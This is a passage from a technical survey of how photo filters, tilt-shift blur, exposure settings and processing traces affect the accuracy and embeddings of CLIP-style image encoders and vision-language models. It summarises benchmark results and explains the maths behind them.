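Removing all colour from the images lowers accuracy on MMBench by about 3 points, with 4.6% of answers changing from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right. This is the closest thing to a sepia result for recent models. Some of the errors are unavoidable, because no model can tell the colour of a car from a greyscale picture. MMBench also has questions about the style of a picture, and an edit can change the correct answer to those. The effect on recognising objects may therefore be less than 3 points, but the loss could be larger with ImageNet's 1,000 classes than with four answer options.

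Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". At the highest strength, elastic distortion (warping the picture as if it were printed on rubber) lowers accuracy on MMBench by 23 to 29 points, and upsampling lowers it by 26 to 34. Darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness lowers accuracy far less. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this drop, with an average of 1.6 points for all nine models in one place and 4.0 for the Qwen family in another, but both are small for a picture that looks almost black.

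However, inverting the colours does about as much harm as turning the picture upside down, even though it leaves the geometry unchanged. Solarising, an old darkroom effect that inverts only the brightest parts, lowers the score by 5.6 points even at its lowest strength. Both edits reverse the order of brightness, so that what was lighter becomes darker. Greyscale, autocontrast, equalisation and plain darkening roughly keep that order, and each lowers the score by 4 points or less. Sepia and global tone mapping keep it too, which is a reason to expect them to be fairly harmless. Local tone mapping can break it near strong edges, where halos form.

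Rotation by 30°, shear and perspective distortion are the changes most like tilting or moving a camera. None of them is among the five most harmful high-strength changes on MMBench for any of the nine models, so the results don't show that geometric changes are always worse. The largest losses come from warping, resampling and a zoom-like blur. No edit in the benchmark shows a new side of an object, so the benchmark can't replace the viewpoint tests described earlier. Left-right flips also turn correct answers about left and right, or about written text, into wrong ones.

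The same ranking puts a rough upper limit on the harm from each effect that makes up the HDR look. The benchmark separately tests strong versions of these effects, with three times the contrast, four times the saturation and heavy sharpening. None of them is among any model's five worst changes on MMBench either. Each therefore lowers a model's score by less than its fifth-worst change does, which is about 6 points for the largest Qwen model and 13 for the two smaller InternVL models. A filter that combines all three effects and adds halos could do more damage.

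### How strong is a filter?

A corruption benchmark increases the damage until models fail. ImageNet-C's contrast filter leaves 40% of the original contrast at its mildest setting and 5% at its strongest. At 5%, pixel values that ranged from 0 to 255 span only about 13, and the picture looks almost uniformly grey. CLIP's 20-point loss is an average that includes such pictures, so we can't use it to estimate the loss from a faded "vintage" filter.

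People choose filters because they like the result, which usually leaves the subject recognisable. The retrained networks in Wu and colleagues' study confirm that the information needed for recognition is still there. How well a model recognises filtered photographs therefore depends mainly on whether it has learned to use that information, whereas an extreme corruption may cause some loss of accuracy that no model could avoid.

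A filter that looks mild to a person can still lower a model's accuracy. The filter 1977 barely alters a picture, yet it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 5 points. *VLM-RobustBench* includes a "glass blur" that imitates frosted glass. At its lowest strength, the blur lowers accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and for most of the model families the loss shrinks as the blur gets stronger. In 30% of all combinations of model and image change on MMBench, at least one stronger version of the change did less harm than a weaker one.

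*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared 90 people with a range of models, including CLIP, on distorted images. The best models were more accurate than the people on most of the test sets, but the models and the people got different images wrong. A model may therefore fail to recognise a filtered photograph that people recognise easily.

The averages also depend on which photographs people choose to edit. ImageNet-Instagram applies all 20 filters to every picture, but people probably use sepia more for portraits and old buildings than for subjects such as fruit salad, where colour matters most. If so, the classes that depend most on colour rarely appear in sepia, and the average drop in accuracy would be smaller on real sepia photographs than in a test that tones every picture. The habit of using sepia for old subjects could also make CLIP more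 likely to classify a modern car in sepia as an antique one.

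## Tilt-shift, focus and exposure

Tilt-shift is best known for the miniature look, which keeps one strip of a picture sharp and blurs the rest, whereas a sepia filter changes every part in the same way. The effect of the miniature look on a CLIP-style model therefore depends on where the object is in the picture.

### Two lens movements and a software imitation

An ordinary lens stays parallel to the camera's sensor and centred in front of it, while a tilt-shift lens can change both its angle and its position. According to *A Novel Multi-Digital Camera System Based on Tilt-Shift Photography Technology*, tilt rotates the lens relative to the sensor, and shift slides it parallel to the sensor.

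Shifting the lens moves the frame without turning the camera. People usually fit a tall building into a picture by pointing the camera upwards, which makes the walls appear to lean towards each other. For example, if a camera at ground level, 20 metres from a building 30 metres high, points up by 25°, the base is 18 metres away and the top is 31 metres away, measured along the direction the camera points. The top therefore looks only 59% as wide as the base. If the photographer keeps the camera level and slides the lens upwards instead, both distances are 20 metres and the walls stay parallel. The building is sharp and complete in either picture, so shift alone should make little difference to CLIP.

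Without tilt, the plane of focus is parallel to the sensor. Tilting the lens turns this plane so that it meets the planes of the lens and the sensor in a single line, a rule called the Scheimpflug principle. A landscape photographer can lay the plane of focus along the ground to get a whole field sharp. For the miniature look, the photographer turns the plane to cut through the scene, leaving only a narrow strip in focus.

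Editing programs imitate this by blurring each row of the picture according to its distance from a sharp band. If $y_0$ is the middle row of the band, $b$ is half the band's height, and $d$ is the distance from $y_0$ to the edge of the picture on the same side as row $y$, a simple version sets the width of the blur to

$$
w(y)=w_{\max}\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{|y-y_0|-b}{d-b}\right)
$$

A landscape picture 1,024 pixels high might have a sharp band of 224 rows in the middle and a blur that grows to 10 pixels at the top and bottom edges. CLIP's preprocessing shrinks the picture to a height of 224 pixels, which multiplies every width, including the blur's, by 224/1,024, or about 0.22.

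| Distance from the middle row | Blur in the original | Blur at CLIP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 112 rows | 0 pixels | 0 pixels |
| 212 rows | 2.5 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| 312 rows | 5 pixels | 1.1 pixels |
| 412 rows | 7.5 pixels | 1.6 pixels |
| 512 rows (the edge) | 10 pixels | 2.2 pixels |

After resizing, nearly 60% of the rows have less than one pixel of blur, so the effect is much weaker in the model's input than in the full-size picture a person sees. The sharp band shrinks to 49 pixels, about one and a half patches in a ViT-B/32 encoder.

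Other tilt-shift recipes blur the picture much more. Meese, Baker and Summers (2023), in *Blurring the boundary between models and reality*, used Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of up to 6 pixels on pictures only 298 pixels high. At CLIP's input size, that would still spread a point over about 11 pixels (measured at half its peak brightness), five times as much as in the example. A test of tilt-shift should therefore give the blur as a share of the picture's height, because the same width in pixels is a stronger blur on a smaller picture.

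The formula does not include distance from the camera. If a church tower extends above the sharp band, its top is blurred even though the top is about as far from the camera as the door. A tilted lens has a similar effect on tall objects, so the miniature look works best on fairly flat scenes photographed from above.

### Why people see a miniature

Blur gives a clue to size because a camera that focuses on something close blurs the rest of the scene more. If a lens with focal length $f$ and an opening of diameter $A$ focuses at distance $z_0$, a point at distance $z$ makes a blurred disc on the sensor with a diameter of about

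$$
c \approx \frac{A f}{z_0}\left|1-\frac{z_0}{z}\right|
$$

as long as $z_0$ is much larger than $f$. Suppose a 50-millimetre lens with a 10-millimetre opening focuses on a car 30 metres away, with a building 60 metres away behind it. On a sensor 24 millimetres high, the building's blur is 0.008 millimetres wide, or less than a tenth of a pixel in a picture 224 pixels high. If someone builds the same street at a scale of 1:76 and photographs it from 76 times closer, everything appears in the same place, but the blur is about 76 times as wide, or roughly 6 pixels. Strong blur in front of and behind the subject of a wide street scene therefore suggests a model.

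Perspective alone can't settle the question. It may show that one building is twice as far away as another, but a good scale model has exactly the same perspective. Held, Cooper and colleagues (2010), in *Using Blur to Affect Perceived Distance and Size*, propose that people combine perspective and blur. They built a probabilistic model of how a viewer could work out absolute distances from blur and relative depth, and report excellent agreement between its predictions and people's estimates. In an earlier conference abstract, *Making big things look small* (2009), the same group reports that the effect works even when the blur only roughly matches the depth in the scene. Meese and colleagues object that the 2010 experiment relied on subjective estimates of distance, and that the researchers excluded 30% of participants for using the "wrong" strategy.

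Meese and colleagues therefore set a task with a right answer. They showed 108 students pairs of greyscale railway photographs, one of a real scene and one of a 1:76 model, and asked which was real. The model photographs were always sharp, while the real ones had one of six treatments:

| Treatment of the real photograph | How often people chose it as the real one |
|---|---|
| No blur | More often than chance |
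| Blur that grows towards the top and bottom | Much less often than chance |
| Sharp strip with nearly even blur above and below | Less often than chance |
| Blur that grows towards the left and right | No clear difference from chance |
| Blur in the middle, sharp at the top and bottom | No clear difference from chance |
| Even blur everywhere | No clear difference from chance |

With the usual tilt-shift blur, people tended to mistake the model for the real scene. The effect depended on the blur being at the top and bottom of the picture, where the farthest and nearest parts of such a scene usually are. Evenly blurred pictures didn't have the same effect. An earlier study by Vishwanath and Blaser found that the direction of the blur made no difference, but it included no evenly blurred pictures, so its results may reflect blur of any kind.

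Photographers often raise the colour saturation of tilt-shift pictures as well, which Meese and colleagues suspect makes a scene look more like brightly coloured toys. A tilt-shift picture from the web may therefore also have one of the colour changes described in the previous section.

None of this proves that CLIP reacts the same way. CLIP is not trained to judge distance, but it could learn from captions such as "miniature village" to associate this pattern of blur with small things.

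### Is "toy car" a wrong answer?

A model might label a real car "car" in the original photograph and "toy car" after someone adds tilt-shift blur. The second label is wrong for a traffic camera, because the car is real. It is less clearly wrong in a photo library, because the photographer wanted the car to look like a toy and someone searching for miniature scenes may be glad to find it.

A benchmark's list of classes can hide whether a model mistakes a tilt-shifted car for a toy. ImageNet has several kinds of car but no "toy car" among its 1,000 classes, so a model tested on them can't predict that label. It might still predict "sports car", or it might choose "toyshop", which is one of the classes. ImageNet-R counts a toy as a member of the class it represents.

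A better test would score the object and its scale separately. With four prompts, a model's probabilities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Picture | Car | Toy car | Lorry | Toy lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| With tilt-shift blur | 35% | 55% | 4% | 6% |

The probability of a real vehicle falls from 78% to 39%, and ordinary scoring counts the second picture as a failure. But the probabilities for the two kinds of car add up to 90% in both rows, so the model's confidence that the picture shows a car has not changed. Its mistake is about the car's size, and people tended to make the same mistake in Meese and colleagues' experiment.

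Such a test would also need an evenly blurred version of each picture. If even blur raises the score for "toy car" as much as tilt-shift blur does, the model may simply associate toys with soft or low-quality photographs. If the score rises only when the blur is at the top and bottom, the model is probably responding to something closer to the cue that people use.

### Evidence from ordinary focus blur

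None of the benchmarks described so far has a tilt-shift condition, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary focus blur. The defocus filter in ImageNet-C spreads every point of the picture over a small disc, blurring the object as much as the background. At high strength it removes the details that distinguish one breed of dog from another. Tilt-shift usually leaves the subject sharp but changes the visual cues to its size. Accuracy on defocus blur therefore may not predict accuracy on tilt-shift, which could lead a model to mistake real cars for toys even if it handles defocus well.

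Two of the 3DCC changes come closer to tilt-shift because their blur varies with distance. "Near focus" keeps the nearer part of the scene sharp and blurs what lies behind it, and "far focus" does the reverse. In a typical ImageNet photograph the object is in front, so near focus should mostly blur the background, while far focus should blur the object itself. Near focus is therefore the better stand-in for tilt-shift, though it lacks the blurred foreground that helps create the miniature look.

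Tu and colleagues tested LAION-trained CLIP models on these two changes and the other four in their 3DCC set. They compared vision transformer encoders with convolutional networks (CNNs), which build up their description of a picture from small overlapping windows. For each change, they plotted accuracy on the changed pictures against accuracy on the originals. The trend line was steeper for the CNNs, so a one-point gain on the originals tended to come with a larger gain on the changed pictures for CNNs than for transformers. The difference grew with the strength of the change, particularly for fog and for the blur that imitates a camera moving forwards.

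Tu and colleagues conclude that CNN-based CLIP models are more robust to this kind of damage. The slopes alone don't establish that, because a steeper line can still lie below a flatter one at the accuracies that matter to a user. The six-change averages reported earlier don't isolate the effect of focus either, because they also include fog, flash and motion blur.

The subjects of real tilt-shift photographs are often small and seen from above, which may make them harder to recognise than the blur does. In the COVAR test described earlier, a new viewpoint and a smaller object each cut the accuracy of a CLIP model by about half. Blurring the surroundings might even help in some of these pictures, because many of the extra errors on small objects came from the model naming the background. Only a paired test that adds the blur to an existing photograph could separate these effects.

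### ImageNet-ES and real exposure

Focus is only one of the things that a photographer sets. For a scene in constant light, the brightness of the picture is proportional to

$$
\frac{S\,t}{N^2}
$$

where $S$ is the ISO value, $t$ the time for which the shutter is open, and $N$ the f-number, which gets smaller as the aperture gets wider. This holds until the sensor reaches its limit. A white mug and a white wall that differ in brightness then both become pure white, and no later edit can separate them. Too little light causes a different problem, because light arrives in random packets. A pixel that collects 25,000 photons varies by about 0.6% from chance alone, while one that collects 100 photons varies by 10%. Raising the ISO brightens the picture but adds no photons.

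ImageNet-ES tests these settings with a real camera. As *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* describes, the researchers showed photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a set with 200 of ImageNet's classes, on a large screen in a dark room. They photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on and then off, and cropped each result to the displayed picture. The test part covers 1,000 photographs. For each one and each state of the lamps, the camera took five pictures with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, which combine three values each of:

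- ISO (250, 2,000 and 16,000);
- shutter time (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second);
- aperture (f/5, f/9 and f/16).

By the formula above, the brightest of the 27 settings gives about 164,000 times as much brightness as the darkest, so many of the pictures must be nearly black or nearly white. With the lamps on, a ResNet-50 that gets 86.3% of the original photographs right averages 79.0% at its five best settings and 4.5% at its five worst. An average over all 27 settings is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on carefully exposed photographs.

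*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) added ImageNet-ES-Diverse. A screen emits light, whereas most objects only reflect it. The new set therefore uses subjects that don't emit light, photographed under six combinations of light from the left and right. Its 192,000 pictures are based on 1,000 Tiny-ImageNet photographs and use the same camera settings.

In the table of their results, "manual" is the average over all 27 settings.

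| Model | Original photographs | ImageNet-ES, automatic | ImageNet-ES, manual | Diverse, automatic | Diverse, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 50.4% | 17.6% | 12.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 18.5% |
| OpenCLIP, base size | 94.3% | 66.1% | 71.3% | 38.8% | 24.5% |
| OpenCLIP, huge size | 94.9% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 45.5% | 29.3% |
| DINOv2, base size | 93.6% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 44.5% | 28.3% |
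| DINOv2, giant size | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.8% | 62.8% | 35.3% |

The OpenCLIP encoders beat the two models trained only on ImageNet labels, but at the base size DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, beats OpenCLIP. Training on captions is therefore not the only way to get this kind of robustness, and probably not the best. Size also helps. The huge OpenCLIP encoder starts less than a point above the base one but leads it by 13 points on ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure.

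These OpenCLIP scores may not be zero-shot. The base encoder scores 94.3% on the original photographs, well above the 87.6% that *Measurement Plasticity* reports for zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder on Tiny-ImageNet. This gap suggests extra training on ImageNet labels. *Measurement Plasticity* provides the clearest direct evidence for zero-shot classification. With automatic exposure, CLIP's accuracy falls from 87.6% to 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and to 37.7% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse.

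Those are drops of 39 and 50 points, whereas ImageNet-C's brightness filter lowered the accuracy of the same type of CLIP model by only about 6. The class lists differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter. Robustness to filters also failed to carry over to ImageNet-ES in a training experiment from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with stronger artificial distortions raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%.

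On ImageNet-ES, three of the six models in the table do worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting, and two do hardly better, even though the manual average includes near-black pictures. This may be because the camera adjusts for the dark room and overexposes the glowing screen. On ImageNet-ES-Diverse, where nothing glows, every model does better with automatic exposure. If this explanation is right, the 39-point drop is partly due to the unusual set-up, and CLIP should lose less on ordinary snapshots.

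The loss on ImageNet-ES seems to come from exposure more than from photographing a screen. At the best single setting, the huge OpenCLIP encoder gets 94.7%, the same as on the original photographs in that study. On ImageNet-ES-Diverse, however, the base OpenCLIP encoder reaches only 82.7%, compared with 94.3% on the originals, even if one picks the most favourable of the 27 settings separately for every picture. Picking this way gives the model many chances to be right by luck, so the lighting, or the way the researchers reproduced the photographs, must account for some of that loss.

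Both sets test the effects of aperture and shutter speed less fully than their design suggests. Everything on a flat screen is the same distance from the camera, so a wide aperture can't blur the background. The displayed picture doesn't move, so a slow shutter can't blur it either. The same probably applies to ImageNet-ES-Diverse, since its subjects also come from still photographs. In these tests, f/5 mainly produces a brighter picture than f/16, whereas in a street the aperture would also affect how much of the scene is sharp.

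## What the embedding records about camera and editing, and whether prompts can use it

Most of the tests so far check only whether a model still gives the right label after a change. An edit can move an embedding without changing the label, as in the mug example at the start, so accuracy doesn't measure how much the embedding records about the camera or the editing. Ramos and colleagues measured this for 47 image encoders, often with differences too subtle for people to notice. Of the encoders, 24 learned from captions (versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2), 11 from ImageNet labels, and 12, including DINOv2, from images alone.

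### Predicting the editing and the camera

The method is a linear probe, as in the viewpoint tests, except that this linear classifier predicts a setting instead of the object's category. For each possible setting $k$, such as a level of JPEG compression, the classifier learns a list of weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$. It then chooses the setting with the highest value of

$$
w_k\cdot x+b_k
$$

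where $x$ is the embedding of the picture. If embeddings held no information about the setting, the classifier would do no better than a random guess.

Ramos and colleagues began with four kinds of processing, which they applied to photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals:

| Processing | Settings | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Three quality levels, each with two ways of storing colour detail | 17% |
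| Sharpening | None, moderate, strong | 33% |
| Resizing | Original size, half, double | 33% |
| Interpolation | Four formulas for computing new pixels during resizing | 25% |

The sharpening filter exaggerates the difference between a picture $I$ and a blurred copy of it:

$$
\text{sharp}(I)=\alpha I+(1-\alpha)\,\text{blur}(I)
$$

With $\alpha=1$ the picture stays the same. If a pixel has a value of 140 and its blurred surroundings have a value of 130, $\alpha=2$ raises the pixel to 150 and $\alpha=4$ raises it to 170.

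Each training picture received a random setting, so the classifier couldn't work out the setting from the subject. On ImageNet, with some caption-trained encoders, it identified the JPEG setting, the sharpening and the resizing more than 80% of the time. An OpenCLIP model with a ConvNeXt encoder gave the best results for all four kinds of processing. Several ConvNeXt models trained on ImageNet labels also did well, while the encoders trained on images alone generally did worst. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but with the best encoders the classifier still did much better than chance. These traces of processing survive each encoder's own preprocessing, which resizes the picture again.

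To study camera settings, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 pictures from Flickr, along with the Exif data that cameras store in each file. The collection, FlickrExif, covers January 2000 to August 2024, with at most ten pictures per photographer per month. The classifiers predicted properties such as the manufacturer, exposure time, aperture, ISO and focal length, and the test pictures came from photographers who weren't in the training set.

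The subject of a photograph can reveal the camera settings. Bird photographers use long lenses, for example, so a classifier could predict a long focal length by recognising a bird. To prevent this, Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each picture. On a picture 224 pixels wide, that leaves a border about 3 pixels wide, and the encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet objects from it.

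Even from this frame, the classifiers predicted camera properties well above chance. A random guess among nine manufacturers is right 11% of the time. All the caption-trained encoders exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%. No encoder trained on images alone reached 30%, though some did best on other camera properties.

In the conference version of the study, Ramos and colleagues found a wider gap between types of training, with SigLIP and most encoders trained without captions retaining much less. They covered the pictures before cropping them, and some encoders trim the edges during preprocessing, which probably removed much of the visible frame. In the revised version, they covered the pictures after cropping, which makes the comparison fairer.

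Another test needs no classifier. For each uncovered FlickrExif picture, Ramos and colleagues found the ten pictures with the most similar embeddings and counted how many came from the same type of camera, smartphone or not:

| Encoder | Learned from | Neighbours with the same camera type |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | Captions | 70.0% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | Captions | 59.0% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | Images alone | 58.3% |
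| ConvNeXt-B | Labels | 57.1% |
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | Images alone | 54.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Labels | 53.1% |

CLIP stands out, but SigLIP hardly differs from MoCo v3. The 70% also includes any effect of each picture's subject. If people photograph their lunch with phones and wildlife with other cameras, an encoder that recognised only these subjects would also group the pictures by camera type. In the masking experiment, predictions were more accurate for unmasked pictures than for masked ones, which suggests that subject and camera are linked in this collection.

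### When a trace changes the answer

A recorded trace does no harm if it affects all the candidates equally. Suppose two pictures get a similarity score based on their subjects, plus a bonus if they have the same JPEG setting. In the invented example below, the score before the bonus is 0.70 for pictures of the same animal and 0.66 for pictures of different animals, and the bonus is 0.06. The rows are five set-ups that Ramos and colleagues tested.

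| Set-up | Which training pictures share the test picture's setting | Right animal | Wrong animal | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | All of them | 0.76 | 0.72 | Right |
| All-diff | None of them | 0.70 | 0.66 | Right |
| Pos-same | Only those of the right animal | 0.76 | 0.66 | Right |
| Neg-same | Only those of other animals | 0.70 | 0.72 | Wrong |
| Uniform | A random share of both | 0.70 or 0.76 | 0.66 or 0.72 | Right |

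The right animal leads by 0.04 in the all-same and all-diff set-ups, because either every picture gets the bonus or none does. In pos-same, only the right animal gets the bonus, and its lead grows to 0.10. In neg-same, only the wrong animals get it, and they come out ahead because the bonus is larger than the difference due to subject. When the settings are random, some pictures of the right animal also get the bonus, and these are the closest matches.

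Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by a vote among the most similar training pictures (ten for ImageNet, one for iNaturalist). Accuracy in the all-diff and uniform set-ups was typically slightly below the all-same baseline, but in pos-same and neg-same it changed substantially for some encoders. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly made no significant difference. Encoders trained with captions were the most sensitive, and those trained on images alone were the least.

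The study shows these accuracies in graphs without exact figures, but the conference version gives numbers for one query picture. With an OpenCLIP ConvNeXt, one of the most affected encoders, four of the picture's ten nearest neighbours had the right label in the all-same set-up, eight in pos-same and two in neg-same. This example shows how large the effect can be but doesn't establish its typical size.

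Ordinary robustness tests resemble the all-diff set-up, in which the test pictures have an edit that the reference pictures lack. A model can pass such a test and still fail when the edit is linked to particular classes. In a family archive, for instance, all the pictures of grandparents might be in sepia and all the pictures of grandchildren in colour. A search for pictures similar to a sepia portrait of a grandchild could return mostly grandparents.

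Zero-shot classification compares pictures with prompts instead of other pictures, so these results don't apply to it directly. The same reasoning does. If an edit moves a picture's embedding from $x$ to $x+u$, and $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the prompt embeddings for two classes, the margin between them changes by

$$
u\cdot(t_a-t_b)
$$

before the new embedding is scaled back to length 1. The shift $u$ can be large without affecting the label, provided it points no more towards one class than the other. For JPEG compression this seems likely, because "dog" and "cat" have no obvious connection with it. Sepia is a greater risk, because "steam locomotive" probably lies closer to sepia than "bullet train" does.

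PairCams tests the effect of the camera with the link between camera and subject removed. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes from the same angle with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, using automatic exposure and white balance and no flash. The task was to find the partner of a given picture, the query, in a collection. Apart from the partner, the collection contained only pictures from the same type of camera as the query in one condition, and only pictures from the other type in the second.

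In PairCams, every encoder found the query's partner, a photo of the same object from the other type of camera, more often when the distractors also came from that other type. The difference was largest for caption-trained encoders. A model that found the partner nearly every time could fall below 85% when the distractors shared the query's camera type. In these errors, CLIP-style similarity ranked a different object from the same type of camera above the same object from the other type. The two types are years apart in technology, so their pictures probably also differ visibly in sharpness, noise and tone. PairCams therefore doesn't show that invisible traces alone can cause such errors.

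### Why caption training leaves so many traces

Ramos and colleagues suspect that the cause is weak augmentation, the random alteration of training pictures. Encoders that learn from images alone usually train on heavily altered copies and must give similar embeddings to two versions of the same picture, which penalises them for recording the alterations. CLIP's training changes little except the crop, and its loss has no term that would remove traces of editing, as the first section explained.

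Researchers trained an OpenCLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder on 15 million captioned pictures, once in the usual way and once with random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. They repeated the comparison starting from a model already trained on LAION-2B. In both cases, the random changes made a linear classifier much worse at identifying the processing and reduced the influence of processing on nearest-neighbour labels. The traces of camera settings also weakened, but by less and not as consistently.

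The traces of JPEG compression and resizing both shrank, even though the added changes included neither. Random blur may explain this, since it removes the fine detail that compression and resizing alter. An encoder trained on blurred images may therefore rely less on that detail.

Weak augmentation can't be the whole explanation, though. SigLIP also trains without heavy augmentation, but it records less about JPEG compression than other caption-trained models do. Its loss, training data and preprocessing all differ from CLIP's, and Ramos and colleagues say they can't definitively identify the source. Retraining large models to separate these factors would be expensive, and many of the training collections are private.

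### Asking CLIP to name the change

The simplest way to test whether CLIP can name an edit that its embedding records is to treat the edit as the class and use prompts such as "a blurred image of an animal". In *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models*, Udandarao, Burg and colleagues (2024) did this for 27 "visual data-types", ranging from rotation, blur and high contrast to cartoons, tattoos and snow. They tested 39 models on two sets of animal pictures, one generated and one made from real photographs.

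The score, informedness, is calculated for each data-type and then averaged. For blur, it is the share of blurred pictures that a model labels as blurred minus the share of other pictures that it labels as blurred. A model that labels everything as blurred gets 1 − 1 = 0 for blur, the same as random guessing, and a perfect model gets 1. The best CLIP-style models scored 0.47 on the generated pictures and 0.50 on the real ones. For recognising the animal, the average across models was 0.89.

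The models did reasonably well on styles such as cartoons and pencil sketches, but poorly on simple changes such as noise, contrast and rotation. Larger models were only slightly better. Udandarao and colleagues extrapolated from the trend across CLIP models and versions of a larger model called IDEFICS, and estimated that a score above 0.7 would take more than a trillion parameters. The estimate is based on models from 2023 or earlier and assumes the same kind of training.

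Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025) got even worse results in *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms*. They altered captioned photographs from the Flickr8k dataset and ran three tests on CLIP and SigLIP. The changes included rotation, brightness, contrast, saturation, blur and perspective distortion.

| Test | CLIP | SigLIP | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given a caption that mentions the change, prefer the altered picture to the original | 41–43% | 46–47% | 50% |
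| Given the altered picture, prefer the caption that mentions the change to the one that doesn't | 98–99.6% | 47–64% | 50% |
| Choose the right description out of 27 | 3.5–3.6% | 2.8–3.2% | 3.7% |

General biases unrelated to the particular edit could explain both of the first two results, which seem to contradict each other. If altering a picture lowers its similarity to captions in general, the original will often score higher even when the caption describes the change, which would push the first result below 50%. The second result could arise if the longer caption scores higher with any picture. To rule this out, the test would have to show that the plain caption scores higher with unaltered pictures, and Anis and colleagues don't report such a check. They do report that the difference between the two similarities is very small, so the 98% or more doesn't show that CLIP recognises the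 edits.

CLIP was more successful in a study that gave it only two options. In *PerceptionCLIP*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2023) applied one alteration at a time to half of ImageNet's test pictures and used CLIP to decide whether each picture had been altered. They tried two kinds of prompt, one that combines the description with every class name and one that replaces the class name with "object".

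| Change | With class names | With "object" |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 89% | 94% |
| Solarising | 75% | 89% |
| Greyscale | 85% | 74% |
| Inverted colours | 79% | 81% |
| Flipped top to bottom | 76% | 77% |
| Rotated by 90° | 69% | 66% |
| Blur | 63% | 59% |
| Brightening | 57% | 59% |

Average accuracy across all 13 changes in the study was about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. CLIP can often detect from a prompt whether a picture is black and white, but it is barely better than guessing on brightness. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt, with a difference of 10 points or more between the two kinds of prompt for greyscale and solarising.

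Newer models that accept several pictures and answer in text still have trouble with some of these tasks. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether such models could tell if one picture was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the rotated pairs of printed letters and 70% of the rotated pairs from Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised 79% and 55% respectively. The models seldom mistook two different characters for rotated copies, so most of their errors were wrong "no" answers. They did well on photographs and much worse on sketches, which suggests that they partly relied on recognising the subject.

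Rotating a picture is also different from moving the camera. *RotBench* (2025), a benchmark for recognising rotated pictures, treats camera orientation as a separate problem, where the model has to work out where the camera was. Good results on rotation therefore wouldn't show that a model can tell an overhead view from a side view.

### How a property can be readable but hard to name

Udandarao and colleagues argue that CLIP's embeddings lack the information needed to distinguish the data-types. In their two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the pictures grouped by animal, with little grouping by data-type. Giving CLIP a few labelled examples to compare against lowered its scores, presumably because the most similar examples showed the same animal rather than the same edit.

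A map of this kind mainly shows the largest differences between embeddings. An edit can make a much smaller difference that is still consistent enough for a linear classifier to use, as in Ramos and colleagues' results. One of Udandarao and colleagues' own experiments supports this. They trained CLIP further on captions that named eight of the 27 data-types, with the image encoder frozen. Informedness on these eight rose from 0.45 to 0.78 on the generated pictures and from 0.44 to 0.65 on the real ones. The image embeddings hadn't changed, so they must already have contained much of the information. Informedness hardly improved on the other 19 data-types.

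The difference lies in who chooses the direction. To distinguish blurred from sharp pictures, a linear classifier computes

$$
x\cdot(w_{\text{blurred}}-w_{\text{sharp}})+(b_{\text{blurred}}-b_{\text{sharp}})
$$

and learns both the weights and the offsets from labelled examples. Zero-shot classification computes

$$
x\cdot(t_{\text{blurred}}-t_{\text{sharp}})
$$

where the text encoder has already fixed the two vectors, and there are no offsets to adjust.

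Suppose, using invented figures, that one number in the embedding is +0.03 for blurred pictures and −0.03 for sharp ones, while another varies between −0.10 and +0.10 depending on the subject. The linear classifier can give the second number no weight and get every picture right. But if the text difference puts a weight of 0.1 on the first number and 0.2 on the second, blur changes the score by only 0.003 in either direction while the subject changes it by up to 0.02, so the answer depends mostly on what the picture shows.

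Without an offset, CLIP also can't correct for a description that is closer than another to photographs in general, which may happen because its wording is more common in captions. If that advantage is larger than the evidence from the picture, CLIP will choose the same description nearly every time. This would fit the third test by Anis and colleagues, in which CLIP scored about as well as a random guess overall but got 0% for most of the individual changes. A linear classifier can correct the problem by lowering one offset.

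### Why adding "sepia" to every prompt changes little

Users often know how their photographs were edited, even if CLIP can't name the edit reliably. Someone with an album of sepia photographs could change "a photo of a dog" to "a sepia photo of a dog" and do the same for every other class. This can help only a little, because of how the scores are calculated.

Let $t_y$ be the embedding of the plain prompt for class $y$, and suppose that the word "sepia" adds the same vector $v$ to every prompt. The score of class $y$ becomes

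$$
x\cdot(t_y+v)=x\cdot t_y+x\cdot v
$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it leaves the ranking, margins and probabilities unchanged, as did the edit that lowered every similarity in the mug example.

The addition can affect the ranking in two ways. The first is normalisation. CLIP scales each prompt embedding back to length 1, so the score is really

$$
\frac{x\cdot t_y+x\cdot v}{\sqrt{1+\lVert v\rVert^2+2\,t_y\cdot v}}
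$$

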